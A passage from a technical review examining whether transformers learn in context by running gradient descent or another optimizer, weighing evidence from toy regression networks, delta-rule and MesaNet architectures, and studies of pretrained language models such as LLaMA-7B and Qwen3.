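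Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested a network on inputs pointing in directions it hadn't seen in training. They trained a network like that of Garg and colleagues on noiseless problems with 20-dimensional inputs, all lying in a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace. Least squares works equally well in any direction, but the network did well in the ten familiar directions and badly in the ten perpendicular ones. Its error rose gradually as the inputs shifted from the familiar directions to the perpendicular ones. The network wasn't simply ignoring the unfamiliar part of each input, because least squares with that part removed made different errors.

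Restricting the hidden weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Even on familiar prompts, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the trained networks once there were more examples than unknowns.

The paper's title is justified, since these networks don't run textbook least squares. The result is less of a problem for premise 1, because no training input had any component in the ten missing directions, so training never taught the network to handle such inputs correctly. And if all the hidden weight vectors lie in one subspace, ignoring the other directions is the best policy on the training data, so a gradient method with a learned preconditioner could well end up ignoring them. Failure on such shifts isn't inevitable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* describes them as angles between subspaces and derives conditions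 under which a single layer of linear attention generalizes to every angle.

Hill and colleagues also found a way to recognize prompts that their network would get wrong. For each prompt, they collected the final vectors from which the network computes its predictions, and found the directions in which these vectors vary most. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same from prompt to prompt, a pattern the researchers call a spectral signature. About 94% of familiar prompts fell within a region fitted to this signature, but only 19% of prompts from the perpendicular directions did. For a network trained on inputs in all directions, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts with a clearer signature also had lower loss. The signature could be useful for monitoring, but it is poor evidence about the algorithm, because different methods could produce the same pattern in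 the final vectors.

### Averaging over remembered tasks

A network might also do well on regression prompts by recognizing the task. Suppose that it has stored the weight vectors from training, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾. It can then check how well each one fits the examples and predict with a weighted average:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w⁽ⁱ⁾, where p_i is proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ_j (y_j − w⁽ⁱ⁾·x_j)²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and the p_i add up to one. This is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior, and no other method has a lower expected error on those tasks. But it can be badly wrong on new tasks. If a network has stored only w = 1.5 and w = 3, and is given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared errors add up to 1.25 for w = 1.5 and 5 for w = 3. With σ² = 0.25, nearly all the weight goes to 1.5. The network predicts about 4.5 for x = 3, where the right answer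 is 6, and further examples from the same line only increase the weight on 1.5.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers do this. They trained eight-layer networks on noisy problems with eight-dimensional inputs and varied the number of weight vectors in the training problems. With up to about 64 weight vectors, the networks behaved like the averaging method, performing very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more, they moved towards ridge regression, which is optimal when any weight vector can occur.

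The decisive change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training weight vectors, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. More training on the same tasks pushed the networks towards averaging below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that a network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did well on new tasks. Networks trained on fewer weight vectors than the threshold can still handle new tasks, but longer training undermines that ability.

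Above the threshold, the networks did slightly worse on their training tasks than averaging would have, as if they had learned a more general method than their training objective required. This favours premise 1. But the threshold was higher for networks with more layers or longer vectors, so a larger network needs more varied tasks to learn the general method. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, lowered the threshold.

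*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorizing to generalizing in other kinds of task as task diversity grows. It is hard to tell from predictions alone whether the two strategies use different internal mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside two-layer transformers, using sequences from Markov chains (random processes in which each state depends only on the one before) instead of regression. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

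The networks used different circuits for memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing circuit pools information from the whole sequence to identify which training chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's probabilities. The generalizing circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what came next. Networks trained on few chains ended up memorizing, and those trained on very many ended up generalizing. With numbers in between, they generalized for a while, then switched to memorizing as training continued.

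The general circuit in these networks can solve the task by counting, so it doesn't optimize anything. The averaging method scores stored candidates by their squared error, which is closer to a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Whether a network learned a general algorithm is therefore a separate question from whether it optimizes.

### A closed-form solver

Regression itself can also be solved without a search. For one input variable and an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a point u is

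ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), V is 0.25 and C is 0.5, so the slope is 2 and the prediction at 3 is 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. No guess at the slope gets better step by step. But the formula requires a division, and attention without softmax can only multiply and add.

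Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, built a network that uses layer normalization to divide. Layer normalization is a standard component of transformers that subtracts a vector's mean from it and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues had used the same method in one of their constructions. Hagiwara's network has only two layers and four numbers per position. The first layer computes the means and subtracts them. The second produces a vector whose four entries are V, −V, a tiny multiple of C(x − x̄), and the negative of that multiple. The tiny entries hardly affect the standard deviation, which is about V/√2. Dividing by it turns C(x − x̄) into (C/V)(x − x̄), up to a known factor that the output weights correct.

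To test whether training produces such a solver, Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size to output the least-squares prediction, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If a network divides in this way, the factor applied by the normalization should rise and fall with 1/V. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs, but neither was the most accurate run. The first construction was slightly inexact because its sums over examples included the query point. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), left that point out. Two of ten runs were again above 0.9, including the most accurate one.

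For that run, Hagiwara broke the output down into the terms of the formula and found coefficients within 0.3% of the right values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is the least-squares answer and any accurate solver would pass the test. The correlation with the normalization is better evidence of the mechanism. It suggests that training can produce a closed-form solver but usually produces something else, which nobody has identified. The result may also depend on the network's small size. Four steps of gradient descent with the best step size would have been about as accurate as the best run, but Hagiwara suggests that two layers may be too few for that many steps. A larger network might solve the task without the formula.

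### Where premise 1 holds

The strongest evidence for premise 1 is still von Oswald and colleagues' single layer of linear self-attention, whose weights matched the gradient-step construction almost exactly. The trained layer also continued to perform like gradient descent when they scaled up the hidden weight vectors, and so the targets, a test that Liu and colleagues' transformer failed. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer looped network likewise matched the curvature-correcting GD++ outside its training range.

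The single layer generalizes so well because its prediction is a sum of products of three inputs, and two such expressions that agree over a whole range of inputs agree everywhere. Networks with more layers multiply more inputs together, so they can closely match gradient descent on the training range and differ greatly from it outside that range. This may have happened to the three-layer linear attention network that Liu and colleagues trained on exact gradients.

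Premise 1 doesn't require perfect arithmetic, because a search with rounding errors is still a search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Similarly, developers train neural networks with noisy gradients, and people still call this optimization. So the plateau at 10⁻⁸ doesn't rule out that a network is searching, and even the collapse on larger targets might only mean that the network's multiplication is unreliable outside the training range.

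But this defence works only if there is separate evidence that the network carries out the steps of an optimizer. Such evidence exists for single-layer and looped linear networks, and premise 1 holds for them, although the single layer takes only one step. Premise 1 probably holds for the five-layer linear network too, at least near its training data. Lutz and colleagues' equation solver shows that softmax doesn't prevent a network from carrying out an optimizer's steps, although they built symmetries into that network to make it easier to analyze.

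For ordinary deep softmax transformers trained on varied regression problems, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they fit the examples better from layer to layer, at a rate that resembles a second-order method on familiar data. When von Oswald and colleagues added softmax and layer normalization to their own networks, the networks matched the construction less closely than those with linear attention did. These deep networks may be approximate optimizers with a limited range, but no one has identified the steps in their weights. Premise 1 is false for networks that were trained on only a few dozen tasks and average over them, if optimization means fitting w to the examples. It is also false for the runs in which Hagiwara's networks appear to use the formula, even though the formula is a general algorithm.

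## Which simplifications the results rest on

The networks that meet premise 1 most clearly are the least like a language model. They have no softmax and only one or two layers. Each token already contains both an input and its answer, every position can attend to every example, and the networks are trained only on regression problems. Premise 2 is that the results don't depend on these simplifications. Researchers have since dropped all of them. On synthetic data, the networks still seem to fit a regression, but the evidence that they do it by gradient descent is weaker.

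### Attention without softmax

Removing softmax makes the gradient step exact and lets researchers compare a layer's weights with the construction entry by entry. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues called this their only departure from the standard attention layer, but it is a large one, because softmax weights are always positive and a gradient step has to give an example a negative weight if its input points away from the query.

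A softmax layer can get around this by keeping its matches small. For small z, e^z is close to 1 + z, so with n positions the weight on position i is roughly

a_i ≈ (1 + z_i − z̄)/n

where z_i is the match between the query and position i, and z̄ is the average match. This is linear in the matches, and a second attention head with the signs reversed can cancel the constant part. For two positions with matches of 0.1 and −0.1, the formula gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the exact values are 0.5498 and 0.4502. With matches of 10 and −10, the approximation is useless, because the first position takes practically all the weight.

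The softmax networks of 2022 matched gradient descent only approximately. One test measured how sensitive a network's prediction is to changes in the query, and compared this with the sensitivity of gradient descent's prediction. The cosine similarity between the two was 1, a perfect match, for the single linear layer. It was below 1 for the softmax networks, though close to 1 in the best case, and also below 1 for linear networks with added feed-forward layers. On a strict reading, then, none of these more realistic networks ran gradient descent.

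In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues tested how much softmax matters to a trained network. They recorded the outputs of one softmax layer in complete transformers that predicted the next element of a synthetic sequence. They then trained a layer without softmax to reproduce those outputs and substituted it for the original. When the elements of the sequence had enough dimensions, the network predicted about as well as before if they replaced any layer except the first. From the second layer on, softmax was evidently operating in its nearly linear range.

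The number of dimensions matters because softmax attention can also predict by looking up the earlier elements most similar to the current one and averaging what came after them. This lookup needs sharp, strongly nonlinear attention. Close matches become rare as the number of dimensions grows, so lookup error rises, while least-squares error hardly changes if the number of examples grows in proportion. Training on high-dimensional sequences therefore favours the linear range of softmax. The linear replacements fitted less well when there were fewer dimensions.

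This answers the objection only in part. The researchers replaced one layer at a time and tested the result on familiar kinds of sequence, so the later layers may behave differently on unusual inputs. It is also unclear which case text resembles, since a language model's vectors can have thousands of entries without the next word depending on thousands of unknown quantities.

### Input and answer in one token

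The first layer is an exception because it serves a different function. In the gradient construction, position i contributes a product of y_i and x_i, so that position must hold both values. Most of the 2022 experiments put both values into one token from the start.

Softmax helps a network join neighbouring tokens itself, because sharp attention can copy a neighbour's vector almost exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the first layer of their sequence predictors learned this step, which they call token binding. The same copying is the first half of the induction head, a circuit that researchers have also found in language models.

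Their theory also predicts when a network should bind more than two neighbours. In some of their sequences, each element reveals only part of a hidden state, so predicting the next element requires several consecutive elements. These can be enough if together they contain at least as many numbers as the state. After training on such sequences, the first layer's output contained the four preceding elements instead of one. A layer that always copied only the previous token would not produce this, so the result is good evidence that the layer assembles whatever the later regression needs.

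Joined tokens therefore seem to be the least important simplification, but in these sequences each element is always the same distance from its partner. In ordinary text, an answer can come any number of words after its question, and the model has to work out which parts belong together.

### One or two layers

Even networks without softmax stop matching plain gradient descent when they have more than one layer. They do match GD++, a variant that also rescales the inputs, but there is reason to doubt this match, because GD++ was not a standard algorithm and has free parameters that a researcher can adjust until the curves agree. It also seems odd that a better method appears in two-layer networks but not in single-layer ones.

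GD++ changes the inputs to help the next layer, so in a one-layer network the change would not affect the prediction. It has few free parameters: one extra number for the looped two-layer network, and two numbers per layer for the five-layer network. The rescaling factor in the trained weights was also close to optimal, which would be unlikely if GD++ fit only because it was flexible.

The compressed formula for the six-layer linear network from 2023 has 16 parameters per attention head. Von Oswald and colleagues derived it by multiplying the trained weight matrices together. The products consisted of square blocks, most of them close to zero or to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the researchers kept only the average multiple from each block. The reduced network reached about the same error as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two. The five-layer network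 of 2022 had failed this kind of halfway test.

The deep linear network is much simpler than its size suggests, and it treats all directions in the data alike. But that doesn't mean it performs gradient descent. The formula still needs at least 96 numbers for six layers, matches no known algorithm, and covers only networks without softmax. The objection about free parameters is weak against the two-layer result but still partly applies here.

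### No causal mask

In GPT-style models, a causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The 2022 construction omits this mask, which matters little for a single layer but a great deal for a stack of layers. Each layer after the first works on the remainder, the part of each target that earlier layers left unexplained. With the mask, the third example's remainder comes from a fit to only the first three examples, instead of from one fit shared by every position, and the errors in that fit carry over to every later position.

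Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, worked out where this leads. Without the mask, the stacked construction approaches the least-squares answer as the number of layers grows. With the mask, it approaches the result of going through the examples once, in order, and correcting w after each:

w_j = w_{j−1} + (y_j − w_{j−1}·x_j) x_j / ‖x_j‖²

This is online gradient descent, with each step just large enough to fit the newest example exactly, which can worsen the fit to earlier ones. Suppose the correct w is (1, 1), and the examples are the input (1, 0) with answer 1 and the input (1, 1) with answer 2. The first example moves w from zero to (1, 0). The error on the second is then 1, and correcting it moves w to (1.5, 0.5), which predicts 1.5 for the first example instead of 1. Least squares would recover (1, 1) from the same data. Adding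 layers to the masked version can't correct this, because (1.5, 0.5) is already the result with infinitely many layers.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments with 40 examples and 16-dimensional inputs, the masked construction's squared error levelled off above 0.1 as depth increased, while the unmasked construction kept improving. They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of problem, which reached an error of 0.0025 without the mask and 0.016 with it. The mask increased the error, but the masked network still did far better than the masked construction can, so it must have learned a different method. When all 24 layers had to share weights, as they do in the construction, the masked network's error was 0.19.

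The better method may be the algorithm von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the layers gradually precondition the current input before a single gradient step. Each layer uses the original earlier inputs, which the mask does not change, and never relies on remainders from earlier positions. A model with a causal mask can therefore still do regression well, although its layers do not simply take one gradient step each.

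### Training on nothing but regression

A network trained only on regression problems has nothing else to learn, so it is not very surprising that it learns regression. This restriction also made the theorems about single layers possible. The next-token predictors of 2023 remove much of it. The largest had seven softmax layers with feed-forward networks and a causal mask, and received one element per token, so it used none of the five simplifications. The predictors' error curves still matched the proposed algorithm, but nobody has identified that algorithm in their weights.

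Von Oswald and colleagues put a separator token between the examples and tuned only that token's vector, to prevent the wrong pairings that had hampered these networks on ordinary regression prompts. Predictions improved considerably, so the network already had most of the mechanism it needed, and the prompt's layout had been limiting its predictions. The networks could also learn a second regression task placed after the first in the same prompt.

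But the synthetic sequences are still regression problems in another form. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a new rule for every sequence so that memorization would fail. In real text, using memorized facts is often the best way to predict the next word.

The sequences also consist of continuous vectors, without the layered structure of language, and training minimizes the squared error. Language models are trained to give the right discrete token a high probability. This difference affects the construction, which uses the gradient of the squared error. That gradient is built from (y_i − w·x_i) x_i, which attention can compute by multiplying and adding. If w·x_i must first pass through a nonlinear function to become a probability, changing w is no longer equivalent to subtracting something from the targets. A language model could still fit a squared error internally to help predict words,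 but its training would not reward that fit directly.

Premise 2 is therefore about half right. Small networks still fit regressions in context without any of the simplifications, as long as the data require it. But the exact gradient step, the best evidence that the networks optimize anything, appears only in the simplified networks.

### Regression by design

Meanwhile, engineers have built layers that take gradient steps because someone programmed them to. Their motive was cost. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Without softmax, the layer's output can be rearranged:

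Σ_s v_s (k_s·q) = (Σ_s v_s k_sᵀ) q

The sum in brackets is a matrix S of fixed size. The layer can add v_t k_tᵀ to it for each new token and then discard the token. Because the layer can only add to S, if a key of length 1 comes first with the value 3 and later with the value 8, looking it up returns 11.

The remedy is to treat recall as a regression problem, with keys as inputs and values as answers. The derivation is short, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, set it out. The error in recalling the newest item is

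ℓ_t(S) = ½ ‖v_t − S k_t‖²

and its gradient with respect to S is −(v_t − S k_t) k_tᵀ. One gradient step with step size β_t, starting from the old memory, gives

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

This is the delta rule. The layer retrieves the memory's current value for the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes a fraction β_t of the difference to the memory. In the example above, β_t = 1 replaces the 3 with 8. If β_t is 1/‖k_t‖², the rule is the same online gradient descent that Ding and colleagues derived for stacked layers with a causal mask.

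Plain linear attention is also a gradient step, on the objective −v_t·S k_t, which keeps decreasing as the recalled value S k_t grows in the direction of the new value v_t. So the label "gradient descent" means little by itself, since it fits every linear attention layer, even an untrained one. The delta rule's objective instead measures an error, and its updates stop once that error is zero.

The Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi Delta Attention on this rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced the layer and tested it in a model with 48 billion parameters. It adds gradual forgetting, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) expresses as a matrix D_t that shrinks the old memory before each step:

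S_t = S_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

D_t has a separate factor for each feature of the key, so the layer can keep some kinds of information longer than others. Kimi Linear also blends each token with the few before it when it computes keys and values. The architecture therefore already does part of the token binding that the small transformers had to learn.

Moonshot released a far larger model of this kind, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69. The other 24 layers in K3 use full attention, because the fixed-size memory in the Kimi Delta Attention layers can't retain every detail of a long text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that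 has three layers with fixed-size memory for every layer of full attention.

Linear self-attention is no longer used only by theorists, since about three quarters of K3's layers use attention without softmax. The results for small linear networks still don't carry over directly, because K3 combines these layers with gates, feed-forward networks and full attention, and is trained on text.

### Solving the regression completely

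A single gradient step leaves errors behind when keys overlap. The two examples from the discussion of the causal mask show this if the inputs serve as keys and the answers as values:

| Memory | S after both items | Recall for (1, 0), stored value 1 | Recall for (1, 1), stored value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Delta rule with β_t = 1/‖k_t‖² | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
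| Least squares | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues reduce such errors with preconditioning. Their layer adjusts a separate step size for each feature of the key as it processes the input. In models with 340 million parameters, this improved recall by 32% over the ordinary delta rule. At 1.3 billion parameters, scores on general language benchmarks stayed about the same. The researchers built this preconditioning into the layer, whereas small transformers had learned a form of it on their own.

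Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, went all the way to least squares. At each token, every MesaNet layer finds the S that minimizes

½ Σ_s ζ_ts ‖v_s − S k_s‖² + ½ Tr(S Λ Sᵀ)

The factors ζ_ts reduce the influence of older items, and the last term keeps S from growing too large. The layer doesn't have to store past tokens, because the solution depends only on running sums of v_s k_sᵀ and k_s k_sᵀ, in which older terms fade. A conjugate gradient solver then computes the output. The layer improves on the least-squares layer from 2023, which had to process tokens one after another and trained about ten times more slowly at 400 million parameters.

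The largest MesaNet has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of text. It normally takes 30 solver steps per token, but it performs equally well with an average of about nine if each solver stops once its answer is accurate enough. The researchers compared it with models that differed only in the attention layer. It predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer on average, and better than the networks that use the delta rule. It was better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on.

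On tests of recalling facts from the prompt, MesaNet averaged 41.8%, a delta-rule network 40.5% and the transformer 52.3%. On unscrambling words after 100 examples, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. Solving a full regression in every layer thus makes good use of a limited memory, but keeping all the tokens is still better for plain recall.

### A built-in optimizer and a learned one

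Kimi K3 and MesaNet perform optimization in the forward pass, and in MesaNet nobody has to infer it from probes or error curves. But people wrote the optimizer, so neither is proof that large models now contain mesa-optimizers. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues reserved the word "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that a network acquires through training, and contrasted this with DeltaNet, an earlier delta-rule layer whose gradient step is hardwired.

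Training determines what these layers optimize, within narrow limits. It sets the weights that produce the keys and values, which determine the associations the memory has to fit. It also sets how fast the memory forgets. *MesaNet* similarly describes training as discovering the objectives but not the optimizers. The objectives always have the same form, a squared error in recalling values from keys. An untrained MesaNet would already solve a regression problem in every layer, but with meaningless keys and values.

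These architectures therefore bear on usefulness but not reachability, the two conditions in Hubinger and colleagues' argument. The success of delta-rule layers shows that fitting a regression in context helps a language model predict text, at least when its memory is limited. It is not evidence that training could find such an optimizer by itself, because engineers built the optimizer in before training began. The evidence for that still comes from the small networks. The mechanism the engineers found worth building in is a better memory, which looks up and corrects values but does not compare possible courses of action.

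## How pretrained language models learn from examples in the prompt

Premise 3 is that pretrained language models learn in context the same way as small regression networks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) pointed out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this idea mixes two claims. The first is that for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights for any well-defined task.

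Premise 3 depends on the claim about pretraining. The hand-built constructions and the networks trained on regression prompts don't establish this claim, because neither involves ordinary pretraining on text. Shen and colleagues concede that "any task" may be too strong, since language models might run gradient descent for some kinds of prompts but not others.

### Weights and outputs of LLaMA-7B

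Shen and colleagues compared the construction by von Oswald and colleagues with the language model LLaMA-7B. In the construction, the key and query matrices keep x and erase y, so almost all their entries are zero. If x and y each had 4,096 entries, the size of LLaMA's token vectors, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would have to be zero. LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse, even if very small weights count as zero.

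This is weak evidence against premise 3, because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Storing the same information in rotated coordinates fills a network's matrices with non-zero entries without changing its predictions. A model could also use only a few attention heads for gradient descent, and average sparsity would not reveal them.

Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could learn the right step size, since the construction divides it by the number of examples. Softmax partly solves this problem because its weights add up to one, so each example automatically counts for less as the prompt gets longer.

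Their comparison of outputs is more informative. They gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where the theory suggests an inner model might be. The tasks included sorting news stories by topic and judging the sentiment of film reviews.

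Fine-tuning and prompting changed the model differently. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on the news stories was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the latter was comparable to the accuracy of prompting with only a few examples.

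So a prompt doesn't work like a short round of fine-tuning. But models from different fine-tuning runs also differed in their most probable tokens, so some of the mismatch comes from fine-tuning. And a language model could run gradient descent internally on a small temporary model, as the toy networks do, without resembling a fine-tuned copy of itself.

### The order of the examples

Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients from all examples before each step, so the order of those examples makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues put eight news examples into ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities changed noticeably. They conclude that its in-context learning is probably not gradient descent.

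The argument works equally well against full-batch gradient descent, least squares, ridge regression and every other method that treats the examples as an unordered set. It is less effective against methods that take the examples one at a time, such as online gradient descent, which Ding and colleagues derived for stacked layers with a causal mask. In the earlier example, where the input (1, 0) with answer 1 is followed by (1, 1) with answer 2, online gradient descent ends at w = (1.5, 0.5). In the reverse order, the first correction gives w = (1, 1), which fits both examples, so the second example changes nothing. For a new query of (1, 0), the original order predicts 1.5 and the reverse order predicts 1.

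Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common variants whose results can depend on the order of the data, and found LLaMA's in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because these optimizers were updating LLaMA's weights, not a small regression model inside a forward pass. A language model might also be sensitive to order because it gives some positions in the prompt more weight than others, whatever method it then applies.

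### The claim of secret gradient descent

Dai and others gave the best-known version of premise 3 in a 2023 paper, claiming in its title that language models "secretly perform gradient descent as meta optimizers". They start from a similarity between attention and training. If attention has no softmax, the examples in a prompt act like a temporary change to a weight matrix, and this change has the same form as the one gradient descent makes to a linear layer. But this is equally true of an untrained linear attention layer, so the similarity can't show that a model has learned to optimize.

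Dai and others therefore also compared prompting with fine-tuning in real language models, and reported that the two changed the models' internal activations in similar ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems.

One problem was the similarity score, which rescaled the activations to length 1 before subtracting the model's original activations. As a result, the original activations did not cancel out, and unrelated changes looked alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two random, independent changes of a suitable size would score 0.25 instead of the correct value, 0.

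The other problem was the baseline. Dai and others had compared their scores with random noise. Deutch and colleagues instead used a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On the corrected score for attention-layer outputs, the trained model's similarity to fine-tuning ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 across five datasets, and the untrained model's from 0.04 to 0.18. A second score, based on changes in the attention weights, was more favourable to the original claim, with the trained model scoring clearly higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets.

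The order in which layers compute is another reason to doubt that prompting imitates fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later layers, but in a forward pass a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent that respects this limit by having each layer make its own prediction and learn from its own error. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

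These results leave little support for the claim that a prompt fine-tunes the model. They are still compatible with the model running a small regression internally, which can be computed entirely in a forward direction, as Deutch and colleagues note.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

For many prompts, a language model may not need to fit a function to the examples. Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Peru:". The model can answer "Lima" because it learned the capital of Peru in pretraining. The two examples only indicate which of the many facts it knows about Peru to give.

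Now suppose that the examples are "France: 19" and "Japan: 16". One rule that fits is to multiply the number of letters by 3 and add 1, which gives 13 for Peru. The model may have learned to count letters during pretraining, but it has to get the 3 and the 1 from the prompt. This is a small regression problem, and an inner gradient descent could be used to find those two numbers.

Researchers call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. When experiments scrambled the answers in the examples, models still had some success. This is evidence that recognition matters, because the result would be surprising if models were only fitting the answers they saw. For example, "France: Tokyo" and "Japan: Paris" are wrong, but they still suggest that the task is about capitals.

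Two kinds of attention head could explain such behaviour. One, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. At the colon after "Peru", it finds the earlier colons and copies "Paris" and "Tokyo". Copying them makes capital cities more likely in general but cannot produce "Lima", which isn't in the prompt.

The other kind is the function-vector head, which two research groups discovered independently. They averaged the output of certain heads over many prompts for the same task. When they added this average, the function vector, to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model still performed the task. With a function vector for capitals added, for example, the model would complete "Peru:" with "Lima". The vector represents the task, and the rest of the network computes the answer.

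In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. To find induction heads, they gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy.

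The strongest 2% of induction heads and the strongest 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, which had misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads did reduce accuracy, mainly because some of them also acted as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still reduced accuracy seriously. This gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally.

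This evidence is partly circular because the researchers chose function-vector heads by their effect on in-context learning. They reduced the problem by using 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test the damage. The trend with size has also only been measured up to 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

How the heads develop during training suggests that the two mechanisms are connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simple early form of in-context learning that training later replaces with a more abstract one.

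Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for recognition and learning. They define recognition narrowly, as identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The heads they associate with recognition move the model's final vector towards the directions that represent these answers. Other heads then turn the vector towards the correct answer. Most induction heads belong to the recognition group, as one would expect from the Peru example.

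Yang and colleagues call the second step task learning, but it includes matching an enthusiastic review with the word "positive", which a model could do from pretraining alone. The learning heads they identify therefore don't show that language models acquire new rules from prompts, let alone that they do so by gradient descent.

None of this rules out optimization, because many kinds of computation could produce a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies how function vectors arise from individual examples, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. A model might choose a task by scoring how well different tasks fit the examples, like the small networks of Raventós and colleagues that averaged over stored weight vectors. That would be a kind of search, but over tasks the model had already learned, and it would not need gradient descent.

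### Fitting unfamiliar functions

Recognition is a poor explanation when the examples come from a numerical function the model has never seen. Language models handle such prompts surprisingly well. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models 50 examples of a random linear function, written as text, and asked for the next output. In one test with three inputs, only one of which mattered, Claude 3 Opus had a mean error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests, a standard machine learning method.

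Vacareanu and colleagues also invented some nonlinear functions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. On one of these, a line with waves added, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The models performed poorly on functions computed by random neural networks. Memorization is a bigger concern with real data. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) notes that memorization could explain some of the impressive results on published tables.

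Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, measured how close such predictions come to the best possible. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves of a chosen smoothness, and gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples. For such functions the ideal prediction is

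ŷ = k_*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y is the vector of known outputs, k_* contains the similarity between the new input and each known input, K contains the similarity between every pair of known inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The calculation has the same form as ridge regression, including the matrix inverse that the toy networks learned to approximate.

As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached this ideal. The errors were well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest known input, so the models weren't just looking up the closest example. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Fine-tuning the smallest model on smooth functions brought its errors closer to the ideal, so it had not learned the best method for these functions in pretraining.

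Low error doesn't identify the method, as the toy networks showed. A simpler candidate is kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the known outputs:

ŷ = Σ_i a_i y_i, where a_i is proportional to exp(q·k_i) and the a_i add up to one

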